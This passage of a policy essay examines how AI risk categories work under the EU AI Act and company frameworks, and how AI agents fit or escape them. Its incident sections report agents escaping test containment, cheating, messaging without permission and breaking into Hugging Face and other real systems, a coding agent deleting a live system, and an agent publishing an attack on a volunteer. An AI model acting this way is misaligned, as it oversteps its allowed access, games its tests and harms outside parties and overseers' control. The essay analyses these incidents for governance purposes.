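Companies also have their own lists. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The company tested new models in each category and rated their risk. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other three.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. To be on the list, a capability had to create a risk of severe harm that was plausible, measurable, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

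OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. This is consistent with the criteria, because persuasion campaigns usually work slowly and their effect on people's views is hard to measure. But those features also make the harm hard to notice without deliberate tests. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, told Fortune that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

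OpenAI's other measures may well work better than a rating. Investigators who find a network of fake accounts can shut it down, while a test score only indicates what a model might do. But a rating comes before release, and an investigation can begin only once somebody is misusing the model.

The change also had a limited effect in Europe, because OpenAI signed the EU Code a few months later. It therefore has to assess harmful manipulation for its most capable models there, whether or not its own framework tracks that risk. The AI Office receives the full assessment, and the public gets at most a summary. In California, a large developer can still remove a category from its published framework, but it must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

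### How do the lists compare with recorded harms?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms that have already happened. Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unchanged. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining sections. The team sorted these into seven categories, along with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

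Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). Malicious use made up 4% of developers' mentions and 17% of researchers' risks, but 22% of incidents. The table gives the share of incidents in each category, with a rough comparison to the Code's four compulsory risks.

| Category | Share of incidents | Overlap with the Code's four risks |
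|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | Little |
| System failures and limitations | 24% | Little: under 1% of incidents involved an AI pursuing its own goals |
| Malicious use | 22% | Some: 15% were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 7% were disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns |
| Misinformation | 13% | Little |
| Privacy and security | 8% | Little |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | Little |
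| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | Little |

So at most about a quarter of the recorded incidents involved risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. Even that estimate is high, because many scams target one person at a time, while the Code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers.

This does not show that the Code lists the wrong risks. Testing for biological weapons is meant to prevent the first attack, and a single attack could kill more people than all 869 incidents did together. The database also counts every incident equally, so an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll counts as much as a death. Its data end in January 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

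The second study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), covered only AI that generates text, images, sound or video. It drew 499 incidents from the same database and a similar one. Two researchers read each report and recorded what had gone wrong, who was harmed and how. Where a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. They found malicious use in 198 incidents, about 40%. Systems presenting false information as fact played a part in 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked sexual image.

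The study partly supports the Code's drafters. Every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind such images used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A duty on the few companies with the most capable models would have done little about those tools, and the EU's separate ban on nudification apps is a more direct remedy. But Li and colleagues also conclude that effective governance has to depend on the application, which is an argument for keeping lists of uses alongside lists of dangerous capabilities.

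The incident databases also miss some harms. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Harms that build up over months, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear. The ten million lost refunds wouldn't appear either, unless a journalist discovered the fault. Rao and colleagues found in their comparison that social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks researchers described but only 4% of incidents. They attribute the gap partly to slow harms being harder to trace and less likely to make the news, though researchers may also overestimate such harms.

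The categories also affect the results. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the incidents, and its choices matched human judgement 84% of the time in a check on 50 risks from the model cards. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, so a deepfake could count as malicious use or as misinformation. Both studies have the same gaps in their data because they draw on the same database.

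Press reports favour harms that are sensational or easy to understand. Li and colleagues suspect that faked videos of famous people are over-reported, and that unauthorised use of AI at work may be common but rarely recorded because people hide it. The manager who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot would probably not appear in these databases.

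## Do AI agents fall between the categories?

A manager who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot at least knows that she has asked it to choose between people. With an AI agent, she could type "fill the bookkeeper's job by Friday" and let the program work out the steps. Agents can search the web, send messages and book meetings, and they choose most of these actions long after the provider has classified the product.

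The European Commission's position is that the AI Act already covers AI agents, though its AI Act Service Desk calls this thinking preliminary. The Service Desk's answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, but that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to include them. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose systems. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to take up agents.

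This reading of the definitions is hard to fault, because an agent is usually a general-purpose model with an interface and some tools. It also has practical effects. Since August 2026, providers of agents meant to interact with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. But the duty to keep a risk file depends on whether the agent's intended purpose is in Annex III, and the provider states that purpose before the agent is used.

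### Tasks that nobody chose in advance

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to clear his inbox. The inbox holds 300 messages, including six applications for a job he once mentioned online. The agent replies warmly to two applicants and archives the other four applications. It has selected job candidates, which is a listed use, although the owner asked it to tidy his inbox and the provider sold it as an office assistant.

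Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, the agent would be high-risk anyway if its provider had marketed it for any kind of office work without excluding hiring. The provider would then have to consider hiring in its risk file. If the provider had excluded hiring, the owner could take on a provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose, but he changed nothing and didn't know the applications were there. Most likely, nobody has the duties of a high-risk provider. An inspector might find a manager's request for a chatbot to rank CVs, but this owner's only instruction was about e-mail.

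A provider could go beyond a disclaimer and build the agent to refuse hiring tasks. That should work for a direct request such as "rank these CVs". When managing an inbox, though, the agent would have to recognise that archiving an e-mail was a hiring decision. A good model may well notice this most of the time, but the provider's documents would not show whether it did.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, find a similar problem with personal data. The Act's privacy protections are written for companies that gather data at particular moments for defined purposes. When an agent keeps taking in new information as it works, there is no single original purpose to check later uses of the data against.

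### A ranking without a ranking tool

Now suppose the manager's agent is a recruitment product. It searches public profiles and finds 60 people with suitable experience who live near enough. Her messaging account allows 20 messages a day, so the agent writes first to the 20 whose profiles most resemble that of the bookkeeper who left. Nine reply, and the agent gives the five free interview slots to the first five to reply. The manager hires one of them, and the 40 people the agent didn't message never hear about the job.

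The agent used a search tool, a filter, a messaging account and a calendar, and nobody would call any of them a ranking tool. Yet it ranked the 60 people when it chose whom to contact first. This has much the same effect as the "top 5 candidates" list that the Commission treats as high-risk, but leaves no list for the manager to overrule or an inspector to read. The main trace of the ranking is the order of the messages. The duty to disclose that an AI is writing doesn't help the 40 people the agent never wrote to.

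Several of these steps seem individually eligible for an Article 6(3) exemption. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, the Commission considers software that writes a job description from a recruiter's inputs exempt. Booking interviews seems even more procedural. But the Commission would assess the connected steps as a whole, as it would a ranking tool that a company had split into parts. The draft expressly applies this rule to agents that coordinate through interconnected actions.

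The draft also treats identifying and attracting candidates as the start of recruitment, so the 40 people fall within the category before they have applied for anything. Under New York City's law on hiring software, they would not yet count as candidates.

The whole-system rule seems to solve the problem of splitting when one company sells an agent for recruitment, provided the rule survives into the final guidelines. It works less well when nobody designed the whole system. The manager might use a general agent from one company, which finds a people-search service from a second and connects it to a calendar from a third. None of the three companies would have sold a recruitment system. The agent itself assembled the combination, and it might assemble a different one for the next vacancy.

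Officials could still classify the combination as high-risk because of its joint output, but they would then need to identify its provider. The employer is the most likely choice, though it may not know which services the agent used, let alone be able to describe their design in a technical file.

### Harm along the way

An agent can also do harm while carrying out a task that is harmless in itself. Suppose it has to arrange an interview and can't reach the applicant, so it calls her current employer to ask when she is free. The interview takes place, but her employer now knows she is applying elsewhere, and she may lose her current job. A provider assessing the risks of scheduling software would think of double bookings and time zone errors, but probably not of the software revealing someone's job search.

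Gardhouse and Oueslati describe two real cases. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live system, which they say caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for building agents, offered a contribution to a software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Annex III does not list writing software as a use, so neither agent would have needed a risk file for this work even if the high-risk duties had already begun.

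Any tool can cause unexpected harm, and no law can list every way this might happen, but courts can still award damages afterwards. This objection was stronger for older software, which could do only what its makers had programmed; a calendar program, for example, can't call anybody's employer. When a product can take almost any action available to an office worker with a computer, officials can infer much less from its stated task about what could go wrong.

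### Missing duties and missing instructions

Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, a policy organisation, conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Some of their criticisms concern harms that nobody has a duty to address, and lawmakers would have to create that duty. Others concern existing duties that nobody knows how to fulfil for an agent, and a technical standard or official guidance may be enough to fix those.

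Deliberate misuse is one gap in coverage. Providers of the most capable models must address it, but a company that builds an agent on such a model has only general cybersecurity duties. Some deployers of high-risk systems must assess effects on fundamental rights, but this requirement doesn't cover private employment, so the manager would not have to do an assessment. Agents may also cause harm by interacting, even if no single output is harmful. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this danger but leaves open whether the models' providers are responsible for reducing it.

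Most of the gaps in standards concern what familiar words mean for an agent. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and reasonable people would disagree about the right balance. The Act's text on robustness concentrates on technical backups, but an agent may fail by gradually drifting from the goal it was given.

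High-risk systems must also have a stop button or something similar. If the manager presses it after the agent has called the applicant's employer, the agent stops, but the employer still knows about the application. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that places orders or makes payments may have no safe state to return to. They want the European standards, most of which are still missing, to explain how oversight, data management and accuracy should work for agents.

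One weaker criticism they make is that the Act names familiar attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data, but not hidden instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The Act does mention inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, and hidden instructions seem to be an example. Without a new law, a standard could probably settle whether they count.

Many of these problems are therefore gaps in standards, which fits the Commission's position that the Act already covers agents. But better standards would not have helped the four applicants in the archived e-mails, because standards set out how the provider of a high-risk system can comply, and in that case there was no such provider.

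### Tests that reached real companies

The best-documented cases of agents doing harm while pursuing an assigned task come from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was running them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions to the test.

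No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. One team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was.

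Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

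Anthropic found a fourth case in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people want. It changed its assessment in September because the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. But it found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the exercises it had set, and one model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real.

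Open connections do not fully explain unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

All of these were cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so they are poor evidence of how often an office agent would break into anything. They do suggest that an agent's assigned task can be a bad guide to the harm it causes, since both companies had approved exercises that should not have affected anyone outside.

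### Which category recorded the incidents?

The incidents did not involve an Annex III use. If they fit any legal category under the AI Act, it is probably "serious incidents", which providers of models with systemic risk must report to the Commission's AI Office. Under the definition quoted in DLA Piper (2025), the incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform does not fit any of these neatly. The Code of Practice also calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which may be the closest match.

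Whether the Act applied at all is also disputed, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased. He compares this unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

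That argument leaves out one of the models. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already available in Europe, so its provider had reporting duties. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on which models happen to be involved. The unreleased model did most of the damage, and if it had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

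OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it did not notify the office of two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident only because outsiders had found it.

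The Commission has responded to the argument about testing by saying that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026) that it would judge each incident separately. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though nobody has established whether a test counts as real-world once the model escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He added that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption did cover escaped models.

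American law may have had no category for the break-in either. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) test it against the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the part about a model deceiving its developer could apply. The agents broke the rules, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone, and even less clear that they showed a higher risk of catastrophe, which the definition also requires. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would often have to investigate to learn whether these conditions applied, when a report is meant to start that investigation.

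Outside the legal system, a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did record the break-in. An automatically generated note in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a "malfunction during testing". That label is slightly misleading because it could suggest that a program had stopped working, when the agents were actively carrying out the task they had been given.

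### The Commission's requests

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests to leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received one, according to MLex. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. According to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), it had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Uuk adds that in November the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

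Lawyers and officials disagree about what the Commission could do next. Barry Scannell, the lawyer who warned that companies could become providers by accident, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Four days later, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Act does provide for these measures, but they would have achieved little against the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never intended to release it and had already locked it away.

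On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

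Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the duty to assess risks applies before a model is released, which legal experts had questioned in October. It would not have to show that anyone had used a model for a listed purpose. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which could then rule on how far the exemption for testing extends.

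## Should AI rules sort by something other than the task?

When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, it did not matter which tasks the models were meant for. Lawmakers could drop lists of tasks and write all AI rules to apply regardless of task, but most of their reasons for starting with tasks still hold.

### The case for tasks

A program that suggests films and one that suggests job candidates can be almost identical inside. But someone wrongly rejected for a job may lose a year's income, which is much worse than an evening wasted on a bad film. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), a comparison of ways to classify AI systems, points out that technically similar systems can have very different consequences in different settings. Sorting by task lets lawmakers require a risk file for the hiring program and leave the film program alone.

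Sorting by task also suits existing authorities. An equality body knows how discrimination in hiring works, and a banking supervisor knows what a bad loan decision looks like. Neither has to learn how much computing power went into a model. Companies benefit too, because a firm can usually find out whether ranking applicants is on the list of regulated tasks before it starts building a tool, when it can't yet find out whom the tool will hurt.

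There is some evidence that people recognise tasks more easily than technical properties. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, asked 361 people in the United States to classify AI systems from short descriptions, and counted them as agreeing on an answer if at least 65% gave it. With the most detailed scheme, large majorities named the right economic sector for four of the seven systems. They agreed on the structure of the input data for only two, and for three systems their answers about it were no better than guessing.

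### Too broad and too narrow

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based, although its recitals describe it that way. A risk-based law would assess how dangerous each system is where it is used, whereas Annex III specifies typical cases in advance. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the Act's risk levels as based on an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission.

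A fixed list therefore includes some harmless systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, notes that "recruitment or selection" can cover both software that writes job descriptions and software that scores candidates' CVs. The first may qualify for an exemption, but its provider has to justify it. The list also leaves out dangerous systems. Ebers's example is health software that doesn't count as a medical device but can affect patients' bodies and minds.

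Ebers also objects that lawmakers never explained how they chose the eight areas. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Act also does not weigh benefits separately against risks, whereas EU law on medical devices does. A tool that ranks job candidates is therefore in the same class whether or not it finds good candidates whom recruiters overlook.

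Some of Ebers's other examples are weaker. Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars are largely outside the Act because member states keep responsibility for defence and vehicles have their own safety laws. These gaps reflect how the EU divides up its legal work rather than how dangerous lawmakers think these systems are. If officials had to judge every system individually, they would also lose the main advantage of a list, which is that nobody has to assess systems like the film program.

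A fixed category can also give a company the wrong incentive. The Act denies every exemption to listed systems that profile people. In *From Categorical to Contextual*, Nannini (2025) argues that, among recommender systems, which choose what to show each person, this rule favours opaque systems that don't profile over transparent ones that do. Suppose an employment agency has two programs that suggest vacancies. One uses a woman's work history, tells her so and lets her correct it, but it can't be exempted because it profiles her. The other shows everyone in her town the jobs of whichever employer pays the agency most and explains nothing, yet the agency could seek an exemption for it.

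Nannini would instead ask how much weight the output has in the decision, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is and how much control the user has. This test would probably treat the two programs more fairly. But a small agency could not be sure of the result until an official or a court had applied the test, whereas it can usually tell whether its software profiles people.

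A broadly worded list of uses can also burden the wrong party. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform uses an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement. This is less absurd than they suggest, since people who never see an advertisement can't apply, and Annex III itself mentions targeted job advertising. The better objection is that the business has no way to test the platform's algorithm.

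### Capability and computing power

Lawmakers could sort by what a model can do, or by the computing power used to train it, as the EU already does for its most capable models. Caputo (2025) sets out the case for computing power. Regulators can track the resources that large training runs need. They can then use "scaling laws", which relate those resources to a model's performance, to roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. The duties fall on a few large companies that can afford them.

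Such a rule can reveal a danger before anyone has chosen a use for the model. But Caputo also warns that the assumption behind it is weakening, because developers increasingly improve models in other ways, such as spending more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many much larger ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it was almost certainly too small to meet the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. They also ask whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large one just because each took less training.

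Even counting the computing power is difficult. The law has to specify whether to include what was used in a training run that failed and had to be restarted, or what another model used to write the training data. If two states count differently, the same model could be above the threshold in only one of them.

A law could avoid these proxies by naming the dangerous capability itself. But if proof that a model deceives its developers brought new duties, developers would have a reason not to look for it. The EU's Code of Practice largely avoids this problem by requiring signatories to test for its four named risks whatever the results.

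Under these rules, a regulator would learn a great deal about the few largest models but nothing about an employer running a small, free model on an office computer. The rules would not help a job applicant whom that model ranks last.

### The company instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole. Ball later joined the White House's science office. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development for general AI models. They estimate that the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier.

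They compare AI developers with drug makers and banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a problem inside it can make its products risky overnight. They argue that AI developers are more like banks because many dangers come from how the developers work. For example, a rival state might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Neither risk would be in a description of a model.

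This approach would have simplified the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in. If the duties had applied to OpenAI as a company, it would have mattered much less that one of the models was unreleased. Officials also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or using.

A developer might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right in replying that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

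The harder problem is how to regulate companies below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal covers only the novel risks of the most advanced AI, and they accept that rules on particular uses may still be needed. If smaller developers' models became able to help build biological weapons, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They call the remaining risks a "vast residuum", which is close to what statisticians mean by "not elsewhere classified". These would include the risks from a company that spends $40 million a year on software for ranking applicants.

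California's SB 53 takes a middle course by combining a computing threshold with a revenue threshold.

### Harm, before or after it happens

Lawmakers could also sort AI systems by harm, for example by estimating it beforehand. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* describes a proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, for five levels based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Systems with negligible potential for harm would face no special requirements. At the third level, officials might have to approve a system before use, and at the fourth, they might monitor it constantly through a live connection. Systems at the fifth level would be fully or partially banned.

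This is closer to what Ebers wants than a list of uses, but it is partly circular. A provider has to analyse its system's risks to find the right level, and the level is supposed to determine whether it must analyse them. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* adds that managers under pressure to cut costs may not want their staff to raise the alarm too often. An average can also hide a serious wrong to one person. A tool that treats 9,999 applicants well but illegally denies one a job because she is pregnant has a low rate of harm.

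The other way is to make somebody pay after the harm happens. SB 1047 combined the two. It would have required safety plans, obliged developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general seek damages if they failed.

Liability for harm doesn't depend on how a system's task is classified. If a general chatbot and a specialised ranking product wronged the same forty applicants, a court could treat both alike, even if only one was on a regulatory list. It could also deal with harms that the drafters hadn't foreseen. But the applicants would have to discover what had happened, and by then the job would be filled. If the harm came from a biological weapon, everyone entitled to damages might be dead before a court could award them.

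### Several descriptions instead of one

These approaches compete only if each system must have a single place in the classification. Librarians avoided that restriction with faceted classification. The best-known example is the Colon Classification, which the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published in 1933. The cataloguer answers separate questions about a book, each called a facet, and joins the answers into a code, rather than looking for the book's subject in a finished list. In its later form, the scheme had five kinds of facet: personality (roughly, the main thing the book is about), matter, energy (an action or process), space and time. A book on X-ray treatment for tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s gets separate codes for the organ, the disease, the treatment, the country and the period.

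Separate codes for organ and disease would have spared William Farr and Marc d'Espine their dispute over how to classify tuberculosis, because a clerk could have counted deaths by either one. A database entry, unlike a book on a shelf, can be filed in more than one place.

The table codes four systems on five facets. The last two systems are the agents from the previous section, one sold for recruitment and the other as an office assistant.

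| Facet | Job-description writer | CV-ranking tool | Hiring agent | Inbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts a text | Ranks applicants | Finds candidates, writes to them, books interviews | Sorts and answers e-mail |
| Autonomy | Suggests | Suggests | Acts | Acts |
| Access to tools | None | Reads the applicant database | Web search, messages, calendar | Reads, sends and archives e-mail |
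| People affected | Readers of the advertisement | 40 applicants | 60 possible candidates | Everyone who wrote, including six applicants |
| Reversibility | Easy before publication | Easy before rejections go out | Hard: sent messages stay sent, and 40 people never hear of the job | Mixed: archived e-mail is recoverable, but only if someone looks |

The label "recruitment" alone makes the first three systems look alike and leaves out the inbox agent. The facets show that the hiring agent has more in common with the inbox agent than with the job-description writer. An official could search for every system that writes to outsiders without a person's approval and find both agents, whatever purpose their providers sold them for.

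Duties could depend on the facets too. A provider might have to log every action if its system acts by itself, and build in a pause before any step that nobody can undo. For example, the hiring agent could call an applicant's current employer only after the manager approved the call. The bias test would still depend on the task and the people affected.

The AI Act already sorts by more than the task to a small extent, because its exemptions don't depend only on how a system is used. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI goes further by using two scales of risk.

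One difficulty is that the codes describe a system as someone has set it up, rather than as it was sold. If the manager insists on approving each message, the hiring agent only makes suggestions. If she connects it to the payroll, it has a new tool and probably affects a new group of people. The provider can't know either fact when it puts the agent on sale, so the deployer would have to supply some of the codes.

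### Schemes that already exist

Several organisations have built schemes of this kind for different purposes. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the use of AI into 16 activities, such as detection, prediction and recommendation. A task can combine several activities. The hiring agent would probably count as information search, decision making and process automation.

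The NIST scheme leaves out the field of use on purpose, so that people who test recommendations in one industry can learn from testers in another. But it can't replace Annex III, because choosing a bookkeeper and choosing a restaurant could get the same code, and it has no facet for who gets hurt. Theofanos and colleagues say that researchers still need to check how well the categories work in practice.

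The OECD (2022) has a fuller scheme, which describes a system on five dimensions, each with several subdivisions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. It includes the applicants and the employer, whom the NIST scheme omits, but it is meant to inform policymakers and does not itself impose duties.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents machine-readable vocabularies for the AI Act. The vocabularies use five concepts to determine whether a system is on the Annex III list: the domain, the purpose, the system's capability, its user and the person subject to it. Once a system is coded on these concepts, software can compare its codes with the combinations on the list.

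Examples from Golpayegani and colleagues show why one description of an AI system is often not enough. Uber used facial recognition to verify drivers' identities, and drivers whom it failed to recognise twice in a row could lose their contracts. Classifying the system by capability as an identity check leaves out this effect on drivers' jobs. VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Golpayegani and colleagues think it could belong to both law enforcement and public services, and their vocabulary can record both.

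Automatic checking would save time and make providers' answers easier to compare. It would not extend the list, so the inbox agent would still be outside it. The result depends on how Golpayegani and colleagues read the Act, and they tried the vocabularies on only three cases, one of them invented. But the vocabulary also has terms for levels of automation and human involvement, so a provider could record facts that Annex III does not cover.

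### What extra facets cost

More facets mean more paperwork, and possibly more disagreement. The best evidence on disagreement is Aiken's experiment, in which some people used a scheme with two facets and others used an early version of the OECD's with nine. On the two facets the schemes shared, autonomy and impact, people gave consistent answers about as often with the nine-facet scheme (43% of cases) as with the best two-facet one (44%).

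But both figures are low, and people never agreed on all nine facets of any system. Small disagreements on each facet can make agreement on the full code unlikely. If two inspectors agreed 80% of the time on each of five facets, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would give a system the same full code only 33% of the time.

Autonomy had the worst results of the shared facets. People using the nine-facet scheme agreed on the autonomy level of one system out of seven, and their answer differed from the experts'. Descriptive labels such as "action" and "decision" worked somewhat better than "high" and "medium". Unreliable autonomy ratings matter here because autonomy is much of the difference between the hiring agent and the older ranking tool. A provider should rate its own system better than Aiken's volunteers, who had only a short description of each system, but it also has more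 to gain from choosing the lower level.

Courts would find a long code harder to apply than a list. Five facets with three levels each make 243 combinations, too many for a legislature to write duties for each. The legislature could instead attach duties to single facets, as with the log for systems that act by themselves. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* describes a trade-off among how well a scheme fits its purpose, how simple it is and how long it stays valid. Laws need to be more precise than a company's internal rules, because a court that imposes a fine must know exactly which systems the law covers.

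*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that companies design their products around whatever categories exist, so finer categories only move the harm elsewhere. The paper offers no data, but American hospitals responded to their payment groups in roughly this way. Still, some facets are harder to manipulate than others. A company can change its product's stated purpose by rewriting a web page, but to change the product's access to tools it has to remove a tool, which might make people safer.

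Given these costs, it is probably safest to add facets only to the records and keep using the list of tasks to assign duties. Libraries do something similar when they give a book one shelf number and several subject headings. The EU's database could ask the provider of each registered hiring system to tick a few boxes on autonomy, tools and reversibility. Providers who made a mistake would have to correct it but wouldn't be fined. Before anyone rewrote Annex III, officials could find out how many of the registered systems only rank applicants and how many already write to them.

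## How should the categories be revised as AI changes?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, few people had used a general chatbot. Five years later, AI agents write to job candidates on their own. If lawmakers never revise their list, it will describe old products, but if they revise it constantly, companies can't plan and officials can't compare one year with the next. Doctors and health statisticians have dealt with both problems for over a century.

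### Emergency codes and new editions

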